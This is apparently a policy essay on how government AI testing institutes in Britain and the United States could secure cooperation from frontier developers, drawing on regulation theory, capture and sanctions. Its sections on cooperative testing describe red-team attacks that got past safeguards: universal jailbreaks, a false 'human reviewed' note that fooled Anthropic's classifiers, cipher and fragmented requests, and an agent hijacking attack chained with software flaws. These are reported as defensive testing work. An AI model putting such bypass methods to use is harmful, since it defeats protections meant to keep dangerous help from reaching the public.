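When an inspector finds a machine without its safety guard, both the inspector and the manager know what compliance requires. Voluntary model testing, by contrast, usually ends with a finding. If testers report that a model gives a novice useful help with a dangerous pathogen, the developer may add a filter, postpone the launch, or decide that the help is no better than what a library offers. Unless someone has already defined how much help is too much, none of these choices is a violation that the testing institute could respond to by escalating.

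The gap is widest for action. A standard for access could be as simple as a number of days, and one for disclosure could be a list of questions. A standard for action requires agreement on which results make a model too dangerous to release.

As Carpenter and Ezell explain, drug regulators usually know where to look for harm. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to measure the damage and estimate its likelihood. Frontier AI, by contrast, involves what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put reliable odds on the possible harms. It is also unclear what the regulated product is, because a developer can retrain a model, remove its filters or connect it to new tools after testing, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after its trial.

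In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a way to regulate before detailed standards exist. Lawmakers would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as making their systems safe and secure. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how each company did so, and more specific rules would follow as knowledge improved. The proposal assumes that many safety practices are still new, that regulators lack expertise and information, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

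Principles suit responsive regulation quite well, since the regulator and the firm work out what a principle means by discussing it. But Schuett and colleagues want the principles to be mandatory. They also acknowledge that principles cost more to enforce than rules and give developers less certainty. A company facing a penalty can always argue that its system was "safe" in some reasonable sense.

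In the meantime, an institute could check whether a developer follows its own published safety policy, and at least tell the public if it doesn't. But the developer can rewrite the policy whenever it becomes inconvenient.

### Harm that comes before escalation

A tit-for-tat regulator begins with trust, so a determined evader gets away with at least one breach. Scholz thought the harm from this was small, and it often is when the breach pollutes a river. The harm is much greater if the breach could help somebody start an epidemic. Suppose each forgiven breach carries a 1 percent chance of an irreversible disaster. After 20 such breaches, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰), however firmly the regulator responded afterwards.

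Baldwin and Black's first objection to the pyramid is that a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels when a risk could be catastrophic. They would also consider starting higher when a lesser risk is serious enough, or when research shows that a problem comes mostly from firms that ignore advice. In such cases, working up from the base wastes time and money.

Model testing leaves especially little time for escalation. Moving from a conversation to a warning letter and then to a civil penalty could take months, while an institute may see a model only shortly before its launch. If the developer then publishes the weights, no later penalty can retrieve the copies. A forgiving approach is easier to defend for closed models because the developer can withdraw them, although withdrawal does not undo harm already done.

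Braithwaite later partly accepted his critics' view. According to Baldwin and Black, he came to agree that different firms need different treatment. Well-meaning firms should get negotiation and restorative justice, in which offenders and those they harmed discuss how to repair the damage. Calculating firms should face deterrence, and incompetent or irrational ones should lose their licences. He still wanted the regulator to start with negotiation and escalate according to what it learned about the firm's motives and abilities. Baldwin and Black consider this a fundamental break with tit-for-tat, which assumes a rational firm. It also fits awkwardly with his earlier warning against sorting firms into good and bad.

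There are two other defences of starting at the base. K. Murphy, whom Baldwin and Black cite, argues in work on Australian tax enforcement that persuasion should come first where possible because people comply more willingly with an authority they consider fair. Ayres and Braithwaite had earlier written that automatic punishment is so expensive that a state can afford it only for the most serious offences. That remark comes close to allowing a regulator to start above the base when the stakes are high enough.

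None of this helps if the first breach causes a disaster. The 1992 book implies a better answer. Its "benign big guns" included drug and vehicle safety regulators that could keep a product off the market. Such a regulator can be patient about a company's mistakes because the public is not exposed to the product in the meantime. Carpenter and Ezell likewise regard compulsory testing combined with a veto as the core of drug regulation. The veto prevents irreversible harm, and the regulator can handle most other problems through persuasion. AISI and CAISI can try to persuade companies, but they have no veto.

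### A top sanction that firms believe in

Giving an institute the power to impose a large penalty would not be enough to deter developers if they doubted that anyone would use it, or if the largest possible penalty were still too small. The legal scholar John Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, called the second problem the "deterrence trap". On the usual economic account, a fine deters a calculating firm only if the fine multiplied by the chance of conviction exceeds what the firm expects to gain. If a firm can gain $1 million from a crime and has a 25 percent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $4 million. If the chance is 8 percent, the fine must exceed $12.5 million. A company worth $10 million cannot pay that, and the state cannot imprison a company as it could a person, so threatening a larger fine would not deter it further.

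Frontier developers can pay much larger fines than this, but they may also have much more to gain. Suppose a developer expected to make $5 billion by hiding a dangerous test result and saw a 5 percent chance of being exposed. Only a fine above $100 billion would deter it.

The state may also be unwilling to collect a fine that the firm could pay. Coffee used the term "overspill" for the way severe penalties pass through a company to people who did nothing wrong, such as its shareholders. He expected courts to resist penalties that imposed heavy costs on the public. Baldwin and Black give the example of a major utility, whose licence a regulator could never realistically revoke. A government would be in much the same position with an AI developer if its own departments relied on the company's models, or if it saw the company as a national asset. Raising the maximum fine may help with the deterrence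 trap, but it makes the state more reluctant to collect the fine.

Coffee also doubted that penalties on a company would reach the people who made the decision. Suppose a middle manager can break the law with a 40 percent chance that the company gets caught, or obey it with a 50 percent chance of losing the job for missing a profit target. Breaking the law may be in the manager's interest even though it is against the company's. Coffee added that engineers can become so devoted to a project that they suppress negative safety findings. At an AI developer, the person who chooses which version to send to the testers may also have a launch date to meet.

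Coffee's remedies included prosecuting individuals along with the company, using bad publicity as a punishment, having courts place the company on probation, and imposing an "equity fine" paid in shares instead of cash. These measures would give a regulator more usable options than a ruinous fine, but they all require legal authority that the testing institutes lack. Baldwin and Black cite the 2006 Macrory review of penalties in Britain, which found many areas where regulators also had no credible threat. However, those regulators could commonly prosecute, even if the resulting fines were small.

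### Fairness and mixed signals

The legal scholar Karen Yeung objected to the pyramid on principle. According to Baldwin and Black, she argued that Ayres and Braithwaite were so concerned with securing compliance that they neglected proportionality and consistency. Under their scheme, a firm that commits a minor breach and disputes it may be punished more severely than one that causes widespread harm but cooperates. Two firms that commit the same breach can also receive different punishments because one was more cooperative.

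One possible reply is to write guidelines that limit the regulator's discretion. Baldwin and Black warn that guidelines can tie up a regulator in costly procedure and may settle important policies with little democratic scrutiny. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted firms to keep a right of appeal to independent courts, and the state to limit the maximum penalty and the offences that could attract it. These safeguards would prevent the worst abuses but still let the regulator treat a cooperative offender more gently, which Ayres and Braithwaite intended because it gives firms a reason to cooperate.

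Yeung's objection has less force against a body that cannot punish anyone, but it could still apply to publicity. Suppose an institute published critical reports on models it had downloaded freely but gave only private advice to developers that had lent it their models. What the public learned about a model's dangers would then depend on how its developer had behaved towards the institute, and a cooperative developer's customers might be the last to find out.

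Baldwin and Black also object that, in practice, the pyramid works best when one regulator sends clear messages to one firm. Their 2005 research for Britain's environment department found several bodies sharing responsibility for the same problem, such as illegal dumping, which the department, local councils and the police all dealt with. Firms may then not know whose demands matter most. AI developers face the same difficulty across borders. In September 2026, when the White House asked them to withhold new models from AISI, a developer could cooperate with one government only by refusing the other, and a regulator that judged the developer solely by its conduct would have misread the refusal.

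Officials may also fail to escalate when they should, because they lack money, evidence or political support. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) observes that gradual escalation has proved difficult in many respects, and suggests that the pyramid appeals to practitioners partly because it endorses their professional autonomy. On his website, Braithwaite responds to doubts about results with a list of studies, including a 2016 systematic review of ways to deter corporate crime. Evidence about corporate crime is more relevant to regulators that can inspect and punish than to a body that can do neither without permission.

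### How small fines can work, and why they must exist

Weak penalties can still achieve a lot. American environmental agencies in the 1980s seldom punished the violators they caught, yet firms seemed to comply much of the time. In Connecticut, according to Heyes, officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed only 21 penalties, averaging $221. Economists call this the Harrington paradox after Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988.

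In the simplest version of Harrington's model, which Heyes summarises, the agency sorts firms into a trusted group and a stricter group according to their last inspection. If it catches a trusted firm breaking the rules, it moves the firm to the stricter group but imposes no fine. A firm that violates again in the stricter group pays the maximum fine, while one that complies returns to the trusted group. Firms in the stricter group therefore have an incentive to comply both to avoid the fine and to regain more lenient treatment.

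Suppose compliance costs a firm 15 per round, the maximum fine is 10, and the firm's discount factor is 0.8. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the agency inspects every firm in every round. If the agency fined every violation, the firm would never comply, because the fine is cheaper than compliance. Under Harrington's scheme, a firm in the stricter group can comply at a cost of 15 and then violate without a fine in the next round. If it violates in both rounds instead, it pays 10 twice, which costs 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 in today's terms. Complying is cheaper, so the firm complies every second round and never pays a fine.

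More generally, a firm in the stricter group complies if

cost of compliance ≤ maximum fine × (1 + discount factor)

| Maximum fine | Highest compliance cost a firm will accept if the agency fines every violation | Highest cost it will accept in Harrington's stricter group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agency can increase this leverage by watching the stricter group more closely than the trusted one. If it inspects trusted firms in only one round out of four, on average, firms gain more by returning to that group. The fine of 10 can then induce a firm in the stricter group to accept a cost of up to 30. But the firm also spends longer violating undetected and complies in only about one round out of five.

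Harrington's model has limits even where fines exist. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that its results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the agency knows their costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory by moving participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance responded less sharply than the model predicts, which they attributed to people's limited ability to calculate.

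Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox*, offered another explanation, in which an agency overlooks a violation in one area in return for compliance in another. Suppose complying costs a firm 15 in each of two areas, and the maximum fine in each is 10. If the agency fines every violation, the firm violates both rules and pays 20. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts because it pays only 15.

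Both explanations show how an agency can get more compliance from a small penalty, but neither works if the penalty is zero. In Harrington's model, trusted and distrusted firms would violate without penalty, so a firm would gain nothing by regaining trust. In the second model, the agency would have no fine to waive.

An agency with a legal right of entry can use extra scrutiny as a penalty, because long inspections are a nuisance. AISI and CAISI, however, need the developer's permission to run additional tests on a closed model. If developers faced even a modest fine for withholding access, an institute could test reliable developers lightly and require several weeks with the next model from any developer that had sent a weaker version. Without a fine, a benefit to withdraw or an outside penalty to rely on, the institute could only ask for the extra time, and the developer could refuse.

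## The case for a friendly posture

In Scholz's model, an agency could secure cooperation without penalties by offering firms a benefit and withdrawing it from those that cheated. A testing institute has no costly rules to relax, but it may be able to offer developers other things they want. That possibility is the starting point of the case for a friendly posture, in which the institute acts as the developers' partner rather than their overseer.

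Narayan, the British minister, made the case for a friendly posture in July 2026, in evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). To Narayan's knowledge, no country outside the United States had pre-deployment access because a statute required it. But Britain was the only country besides the United States testing closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Narayan credited "state capacity", meaning that the government had built a team companies were willing to work with. The minister did not rule out legislation but called Britain's access "very tenuous" and wanted to judge any change by whether it would preserve that access.

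The argument assumes that developers have information that testers cannot get elsewhere, and that a legal order could not extract all of it. It also assumes that the institutes give developers something useful in return, and that companies are more open with a body that cannot punish them.

### What developers can share

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes how AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. The testing also covered ChatGPT Agent, which was released in July and can operate websites for a user. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It switched off certain protections so that they could attack one part of the system at a time, and disabled the system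 that would normally have banned their accounts. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations, which helped them find weaknesses faster.

Both institutes had similar access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Their testers received versions of a model ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. They saw how Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful requests and answers, scored each attempt. Anthropic also told them which vulnerabilities it already knew about.

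Ordinary customers don't get the access that AISI had. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for malicious users to find without it. The access clearly improved the testing, but the number of flaws found therefore overstates how exposed the public was.

### What a legal order could not specify

A law could require much of what the two companies handed over. They have now published what useful access involves, so a bill could list an unprotected model, the safeguard documents and the classifier scores as requirements.

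The companies also gave help that would be harder to write into law. OpenAI's staff met with AISI's about once a week and built special test configurations in response to earlier results. Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. An order issued in advance could not have described those configurations, because nobody yet knew which results would call for them. It could have required "reasonable assistance", but an engineer could arguably meet that requirement by answering only the exact questions asked.

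Goodwill therefore matters most for interpreting a test and deciding what to try next. The need for goodwill is a weaker reason to let the developer decide which model testers get, which documents they see and how long they have.

### What the institutes offer in return

One attraction of a friendly posture is expertise. In July 2025 the American centre, then called CAISI, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent. Its team found two software vulnerabilities and at first thought other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting them. The team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed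 the problem within one business day.

Governments also know things that companies cannot easily learn. When Britain founded its institute, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes how the company worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, to develop a classifier to detect nuclear misuse. Anthropic then used it on real conversations with its model Claude. The agency is not a testing institute, but the project supports the claim that developers value government secrets enough to work for access to the people who know them.

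Taxpayers fund the institutes, so developers also get specialist testing at public expense. This matters less to a rich company, which can hire its own testers. OpenAI said its other testing of biological safeguards came to more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. Anthropic thought specialist teams complemented its public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The bounties brought in many varied reports, while the specialists could find subtler attacks.

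Finally, government testing can make a product look more trustworthy. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems" and linked the partnerships to wider adoption of AI, though it gave no figures. Testing has this effect only if customers believe the institute would have spoken up about a serious problem, so a developer that wants the credibility has some interest in the institute's independence.

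The formula from Scholz's model can show whether such benefits are enough. Suppose full cooperation costs a developer 6 for each release, in staff time and delay. The institute finds flaws worth 5 to the developer, and the credibility is worth 4, so the developer gains 3 overall. If it instead sends a weak model at the last minute, it spends almost nothing and learns nothing, but still gets the 4. The institute then refuses to work with it again, which leaves it with 0 in later rounds. The developer will cooperate fully if its discount factor is at least

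(4−3)/(4−0) = 0.25

Almost any company is that patient. But suppose the developer's own testers would have caught half of those flaws anyway, measured by value. The institute's findings are then worth only 2.5, the net gain from cooperation falls to 0.5, and the threshold rises to

(4−0.5)/(4−0) = 0.875

In the earlier example, a developer that sees a 30 percent chance of its next release deciding the race would have a discount factor of about 0.66 and would no longer cooperate. As a company's own testers improve, the institute can rely less on its own expertise to keep the company interested.

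The calculation also rests on the generous assumption that the institute would notice the weak model and stop working with the developer. Ending work with a leading developer would lose the institute the access it exists to obtain, so the developer may doubt that it would do this over one bad experience. The benefits are a better explanation of why companies start cooperating than of why they would continue once cooperation became burdensome.

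### Candour without punishment

One argument for a friendly posture is that people tell more to a body that cannot punish them. The obvious precedent is confidential reporting in aviation, where pilots can describe their mistakes to such a body. Anthropic's list of known vulnerabilities fits this pattern, since a company's lawyers might well object to giving the same list to an agency that could fine the company for each item.

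However, neither AISI nor CAISI has ever been able to penalise developers, so nobody can compare what developers told them with and without that threat. The companies may have been open because the testers were good, or because the companies had little to hide. In the coal mines Ayres and Braithwaite describe, safety directors confided in inspectors who could prosecute, so enforcement powers don't always prevent candour. How people expect an inspector to use the information may matter more than the inspector's powers. An agency with penalties could perhaps get much of the same candour by promising not to punish anything a company reported voluntarily.

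### What cooperative testing has found

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during the 2025 collaboration. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to enforce its policies better, and some to train its classifiers further. AISI's findings included configuration flaws that let harmful material pass into or out of the system without triggering moderation. It also found universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, and OpenAI used these to measure and improve its monitoring.

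AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI would probably notice a real attacker doing this and eventually ban the account.

The institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the company's main defence against jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Simply adding a false note that a human had reviewed the material could get it past the classifier. Other attacks hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into innocent-looking fragments. Anthropic patched the false-note weakness, but it responded to one universal jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards to stop the whole class of attack, which is the most substantial action by a developer in either company's account.

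The institutes' own totals are larger but less detailed. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), counts "dozens" of vulnerabilities from AISI's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also lists research that needed a willing partner, including a study with Anthropic of how small amounts of corrupted training data can plant a hidden weakness in a model. In December 2025 AISI reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. Every system it tested was still vulnerable, and protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). Government testing probably contributed to the improvement, but the companies were also doing a great deal of their own testing.

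Much of the detailed record comes from the companies. NIST (2025) cited "concrete security improvements" resulting from the American centre's work and referred readers to the OpenAI and Anthropic posts for details. Both companies published on 12 September 2025 and had an interest in presenting a successful partnership. Neither said how many flaws the institutes found before launch, how many it decided not to fix, or whether any finding delayed a release. The American team had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released product later, so the two flaws that OpenAI fixed in a day had probably already reached users.

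These results are good evidence that cooperative testing finds real problems and that developers fix at least some of them, but much weaker evidence about whether a developer would postpone a launch for three months if that were the only adequate fix.

### The posture in the 2025 renamings

Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, but they gave different reasons. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the change from "Safety" to "Security" reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other government programmes. It would test models wherever they came from, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

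The narrower remit may have won developers over, although Kyle did not present the new name as a way to do so, because a company usually wants to fix a security flaw and may resent a government's opinion on its model's politics. By September 2025 AISI was describing its purpose partly as a service to companies. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the safeguards work aims to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure.

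The American announcement favoured industry more openly. In the Commerce Department's statement, Howard Lutnick said that national security had long been a "guise" for censorship and regulation, and promised "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had no power to limit anybody, so Lutnick was mostly announcing a change of attitude. The new centre would focus on "demonstrable risks" and help industry develop voluntary standards.

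Observers disagreed about how much the renaming changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the centre as having the same core mission under a new name. Testing continued, but public accountability weakened when the centre later stopped publishing reports on the models it reviewed.

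Neither Kyle nor Lutnick argued that a friendlier institute would get better access. Narayan's explanation came more than a year later, after AISI had obtained the access. The explanation may still be correct, but the British government does not seem to have renamed the institute to test it.

### How goodwill can lead to capture

An institute that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason not to embarrass the developer over the current one. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differed. If developers captured AISI, the two assessments might stop differing, and the arrangement would appear to be working well.

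Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied nursing home inspectors in Australia and found three distinct forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' difficulties in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness in enforcing them. An inspector who showed one form did not necessarily show the others.

At a testing institute, identification might mean treating the developers' commercial success as part of the job. The American centre's mandate includes this, since the centre must defend American technology against foreign regulation. Sympathy might mean accepting a short testing period because the testers know the company's engineers are under pressure. Lack of toughness is harder to observe in a body that cannot punish, but it would include leaving a serious finding out of a public report.

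#### Staff movement

Both institutes recruit from the laboratories, since few other people know how to test a frontier model. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, previously worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly moved in the other direction. She was the American institute's first director when it signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and she joined Anthropic the following year. There is no public evidence that she favoured Anthropic while in office, and no public count of how many testers have made similar moves.

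The better-documented British cases concern politicians and advisers. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. Officials who reviewed the appointment found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office with the job in mind, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. Matt Clifford, the architect of Britain's AI strategy, resigned as chair of a public research agency after an MP questioned his new role at Anthropic, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported. Neither man was testing models, but both cases show how closely government and the AI industry overlap.

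Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than the private sector, so testers may have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the companies. But given Makkai and Braithwaite's distinction, a background in an AI laboratory should not be taken as proof that a tester will be lenient. A former OpenAI engineer may sympathise with old colleagues and still be the person most likely to break the company's safeguards. A waiting period before testers can join a company they have tested would address the financial incentive without excluding such engineers.

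The American government has reportedly treated past work for an AI company as a disqualification. Collin Burns lost the directorship of CAISI in April 2026 after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. A Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

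#### Control over publication

When AISI published its first test results in May 2024, it identified five models by colour instead of by name, so readers could not hold any company responsible for a poor score. AISI now has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes joint publications. A co-author has some say over a paper, though there is no public evidence that Google DeepMind has blocked one.

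The American terms are harder to examine. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, so outsiders could not check whether it allowed developers to veto or edit reports.

The clearest known case of suppression came from the government. In June 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented an executive order. The White House later asked the centre's officials for informal reports, which also suggests suppression by the government. Ayres and Braithwaite worried about firms capturing a regulator, but an institute with no legal independence can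 also come under politicians' control, whatever the firms want.

#### Softened findings

No public evidence shows that either institute has weakened a finding to please a developer. AISI has published some unwelcome findings, including that it could get past the safeguards of every system it tested. In 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that the British government was warning business leaders about such threats at the time.

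This is only mildly reassuring. A general statement that all systems are vulnerable does not single out any developer, and a finding that a model is unusually powerful can help advertise it. A report that named a developer, criticised its safeguards and was published despite its objections would be stronger evidence of independence. Outsiders also cannot compare the published findings with what the testers first told the company, so they would be unlikely to notice if an institute had softened its findings before publication.

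### Bringing in a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite called their remedy for capture tripartism. It gives a public interest group, such as the workers' trade union in a factory, the same information and standing as the regulator. A firm then gains little by winning over the regulator alone, because the union could still take the firm to court. The group might also be captured or insist on punishing harmless breaches, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

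Model testing has no equivalent. An outside group could not sue a developer for withholding a model, because no law obliges the developer to supply one. Even Parliament has struggled to get a meeting with AISI. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and had received confirmation only that week. A campaign group with no official standing would probably have waited longer.

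Sharing everything would also be dangerous. Anyone who learns of a universal jailbreak can use it to misuse the model until the developer fixes it, and some tests rely on classified knowledge. Developers might also be less candid with the institute if a critic were present, which would weaken the justification for a friendly posture.

A third party could do much of the job without seeing the attacks. For each release, an independent evaluator with security clearance could receive a record of when the testers got access, whether they had the final version, what the developer did about each finding, and which testers had since gone to work for the developer. Suppose the record listed 14 serious findings, of which the developer had fixed 11, disputed two and postponed one. These details would not help anyone build a weapon, but if the institute's public summary called the safeguards strong,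 the evaluator would know to ask about the three unfixed findings.

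## Sanctions held by others and the threat of legislation

An independent evaluator could ask a developer why it had left three serious findings unfixed, but could not force it to answer. Other bodies have more power: governments buy AI models, consumer regulators can demand documents, insurers and customers can withdraw their business, and legislatures can give testing institutes the powers they lack. An institute might manage without a sanction of its own if developers believed that refusing to cooperate would lead one of these bodies to act.

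A sanction held by others gives a developer reason to cooperate with testers only if refusing makes the sanction more likely. Suppose losing government business would cost a developer 50, and it sees a 10 percent chance of this if it cooperates with testing and a 12 percent chance if it refuses. Refusing then adds only 0.02 × 50 = 1 to its expected losses. If the two chances were equal, refusing would add nothing, however large the loss.

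### How weak regulators borrow strength

Braithwaite considered a similar problem in a 2005 working paper, published as an article in 2006, about poor countries whose regulators could not afford to punish large companies. His solution, which he credited to his colleague Peter Drahos, was for the regulator to escalate by adding allies. The regulator begins by letting a company regulate itself. If that fails, it brings in two outside partners, such as a professional body and a campaign group. If the company still resists, the regulator brings in two more.

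Private groups can do the same. In one of Braithwaite's examples, a local human rights group first publicises an abuse. It then enlists Human Rights Watch and the American embassy, and later the European Union's embassy, United Nations agencies and an investigative journalist. The group controls none of them, but each can put pressure on the abuser in ways the group cannot. Braithwaite advised weak organisations to work with those that already had power instead of waiting to acquire their own.

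Only an organisation with enough connections can escalate like this. In the United States, the best-connected body on AI is probably the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that first officially met on 15 October 2026. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), its four leaders include the director of national intelligence, who chairs it, a Pentagon undersecretary, and Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. None of the four is from CAISSI, so the testers would have to persuade the task force to act for them. AISI is better placed in one respect, because it sits inside a government department whose minister answers to Parliament.

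Braithwaite also suggested paying insiders to enforce the law. Under some American statutes, a whistleblower can sue a company on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which Braithwaite put at 25 percent. He reported that such suits over false claims to the US government had recovered more than $12 billion since Congress revised the law in 1986.

This could help testers, who cannot tell on their own whether a company has sent them a weaker model, because an engineer at the company would know. But the law concerns companies that cheat the government out of money, and a developer that lends a model for testing is not asking to be paid. An insider might have a case if a federal department bought only tested models and the developer lied about the testing to make a sale.

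Braithwaite thought that even regulators with allies needed a severe penalty, "a big stick", at the top of the pyramid for responsive regulation to work, and that poor countries would find one expensive.

### A pyramid with three sides

Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and Darren Sinclair generalized the same idea in a 1998 book. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) later explained in *Smart regulation* that the book's enforcement pyramid has three sides: action by the state, self-regulation by the industry, and pressure from third parties. The third parties may be commercial, such as insurers and banks, or non-commercial, such as environmental groups.

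An entire enforcement pyramid can operate on the third side. The Forest Stewardship Council sets standards for sustainable forestry and oversees the bodies that certify timber. Its most severe sanction is that consumers stop buying wood without its label, which requires no government action. Enforcement can also move from one side to another. An American nuclear industry body spent five years trying to persuade reluctant power plant operators before it turned to the government regulator, which could close their plants.

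Gunningham and Sinclair warn that some combinations have gaps. In some, nobody can apply more than moderate pressure. Others have mild and severe responses but nothing in between, so the government has to supply the missing steps or help somebody else do so. Like Baldwin and Black, they oppose gradual escalation where the harm could be catastrophic. They also oppose it where the regulator has only one chance to influence the firm.

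An AI testing institute can complain to a developer in private, and a government can stop buying from that developer altogether, but few established responses fall between the two in severity.

### The responses available

The table lists what might follow if a developer refused to provide a model, or provided it too late to test properly.

| Response | Who decides | Cost to the developer | Credibility as a threat |
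|---|---|---|---|
| Private criticism | The institute | Very low | High |
| Naming the developer | The institute, if its government allows it | Low to moderate | Low so far |
| Publishing test results | The institute, if its government allows it | High if there is a serious flaw | Moderate in Britain, low in the United States |
| Withdrawing help | The institute | Low for a company with strong testers | Low, because the institute also loses |
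| Loss of government contracts | Government purchasers | High | High in general, unproven for testing |
| Consumer investigation | The consumer regulator | High | Moderate for false claims, low for a refusal |
| Pressure from insurers and customers | Insurers and customers | Possibly high | Low while they lack information |

An institute can always criticize a company privately, because doing so takes little effort. Taking the complaint to senior management can be worthwhile, since the chief executive may not know that a product team sent the testers a model three days before launch. If the chief executive approved the timing, the complaint will probably achieve nothing.

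Publicly naming a developer is the easiest way to fill the gap in the middle of the enforcement pyramid. An institute could publish the dates when it received each model and when the model launched, without revealing the model's weaknesses. Executives tend to care about bad publicity, so even a short entry in a public table might matter to them. It would matter most if every other developer had cooperated, whereas if three out of five had refused, each could defend itself by pointing to the other two.

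If a developer refuses testing, an institute can also test its product after launch through an ordinary customer account and publish the results. The testers would learn less this way, because the developer would probably not suspend its account bans for them, as OpenAI did for AISI. But the threat of publication would give the developer a reason to prefer private testing before launch. That threat is weaker in the United States, where officials told the centre to pause its public reports.

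The institute would lose access if it withdrew all help, but it could withdraw some. For example, it might keep testing the models of a developer that provided them late, but assign its scarcest specialists to companies that had allowed more time. The developer would lose some of the benefit of cooperating, and the institute would keep some access.

### Government contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

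The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest example so far of a government using its purchasing power against a frontier developer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

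The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March 2026. The designation kept the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations. DW reported that President Trump also ordered federal agencies to halt their contracts with Anthropic, and that military suppliers had to certify that they did not use its models. Anthropic therefore stood to lose much more than one contract. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* mentions fears that the company would become "an industry pariah" and lose customers outside defence.

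Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked one of them, ruling for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law, according to MeriTalk. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its criticism and wanted to make a public example of it, Michigan Public reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

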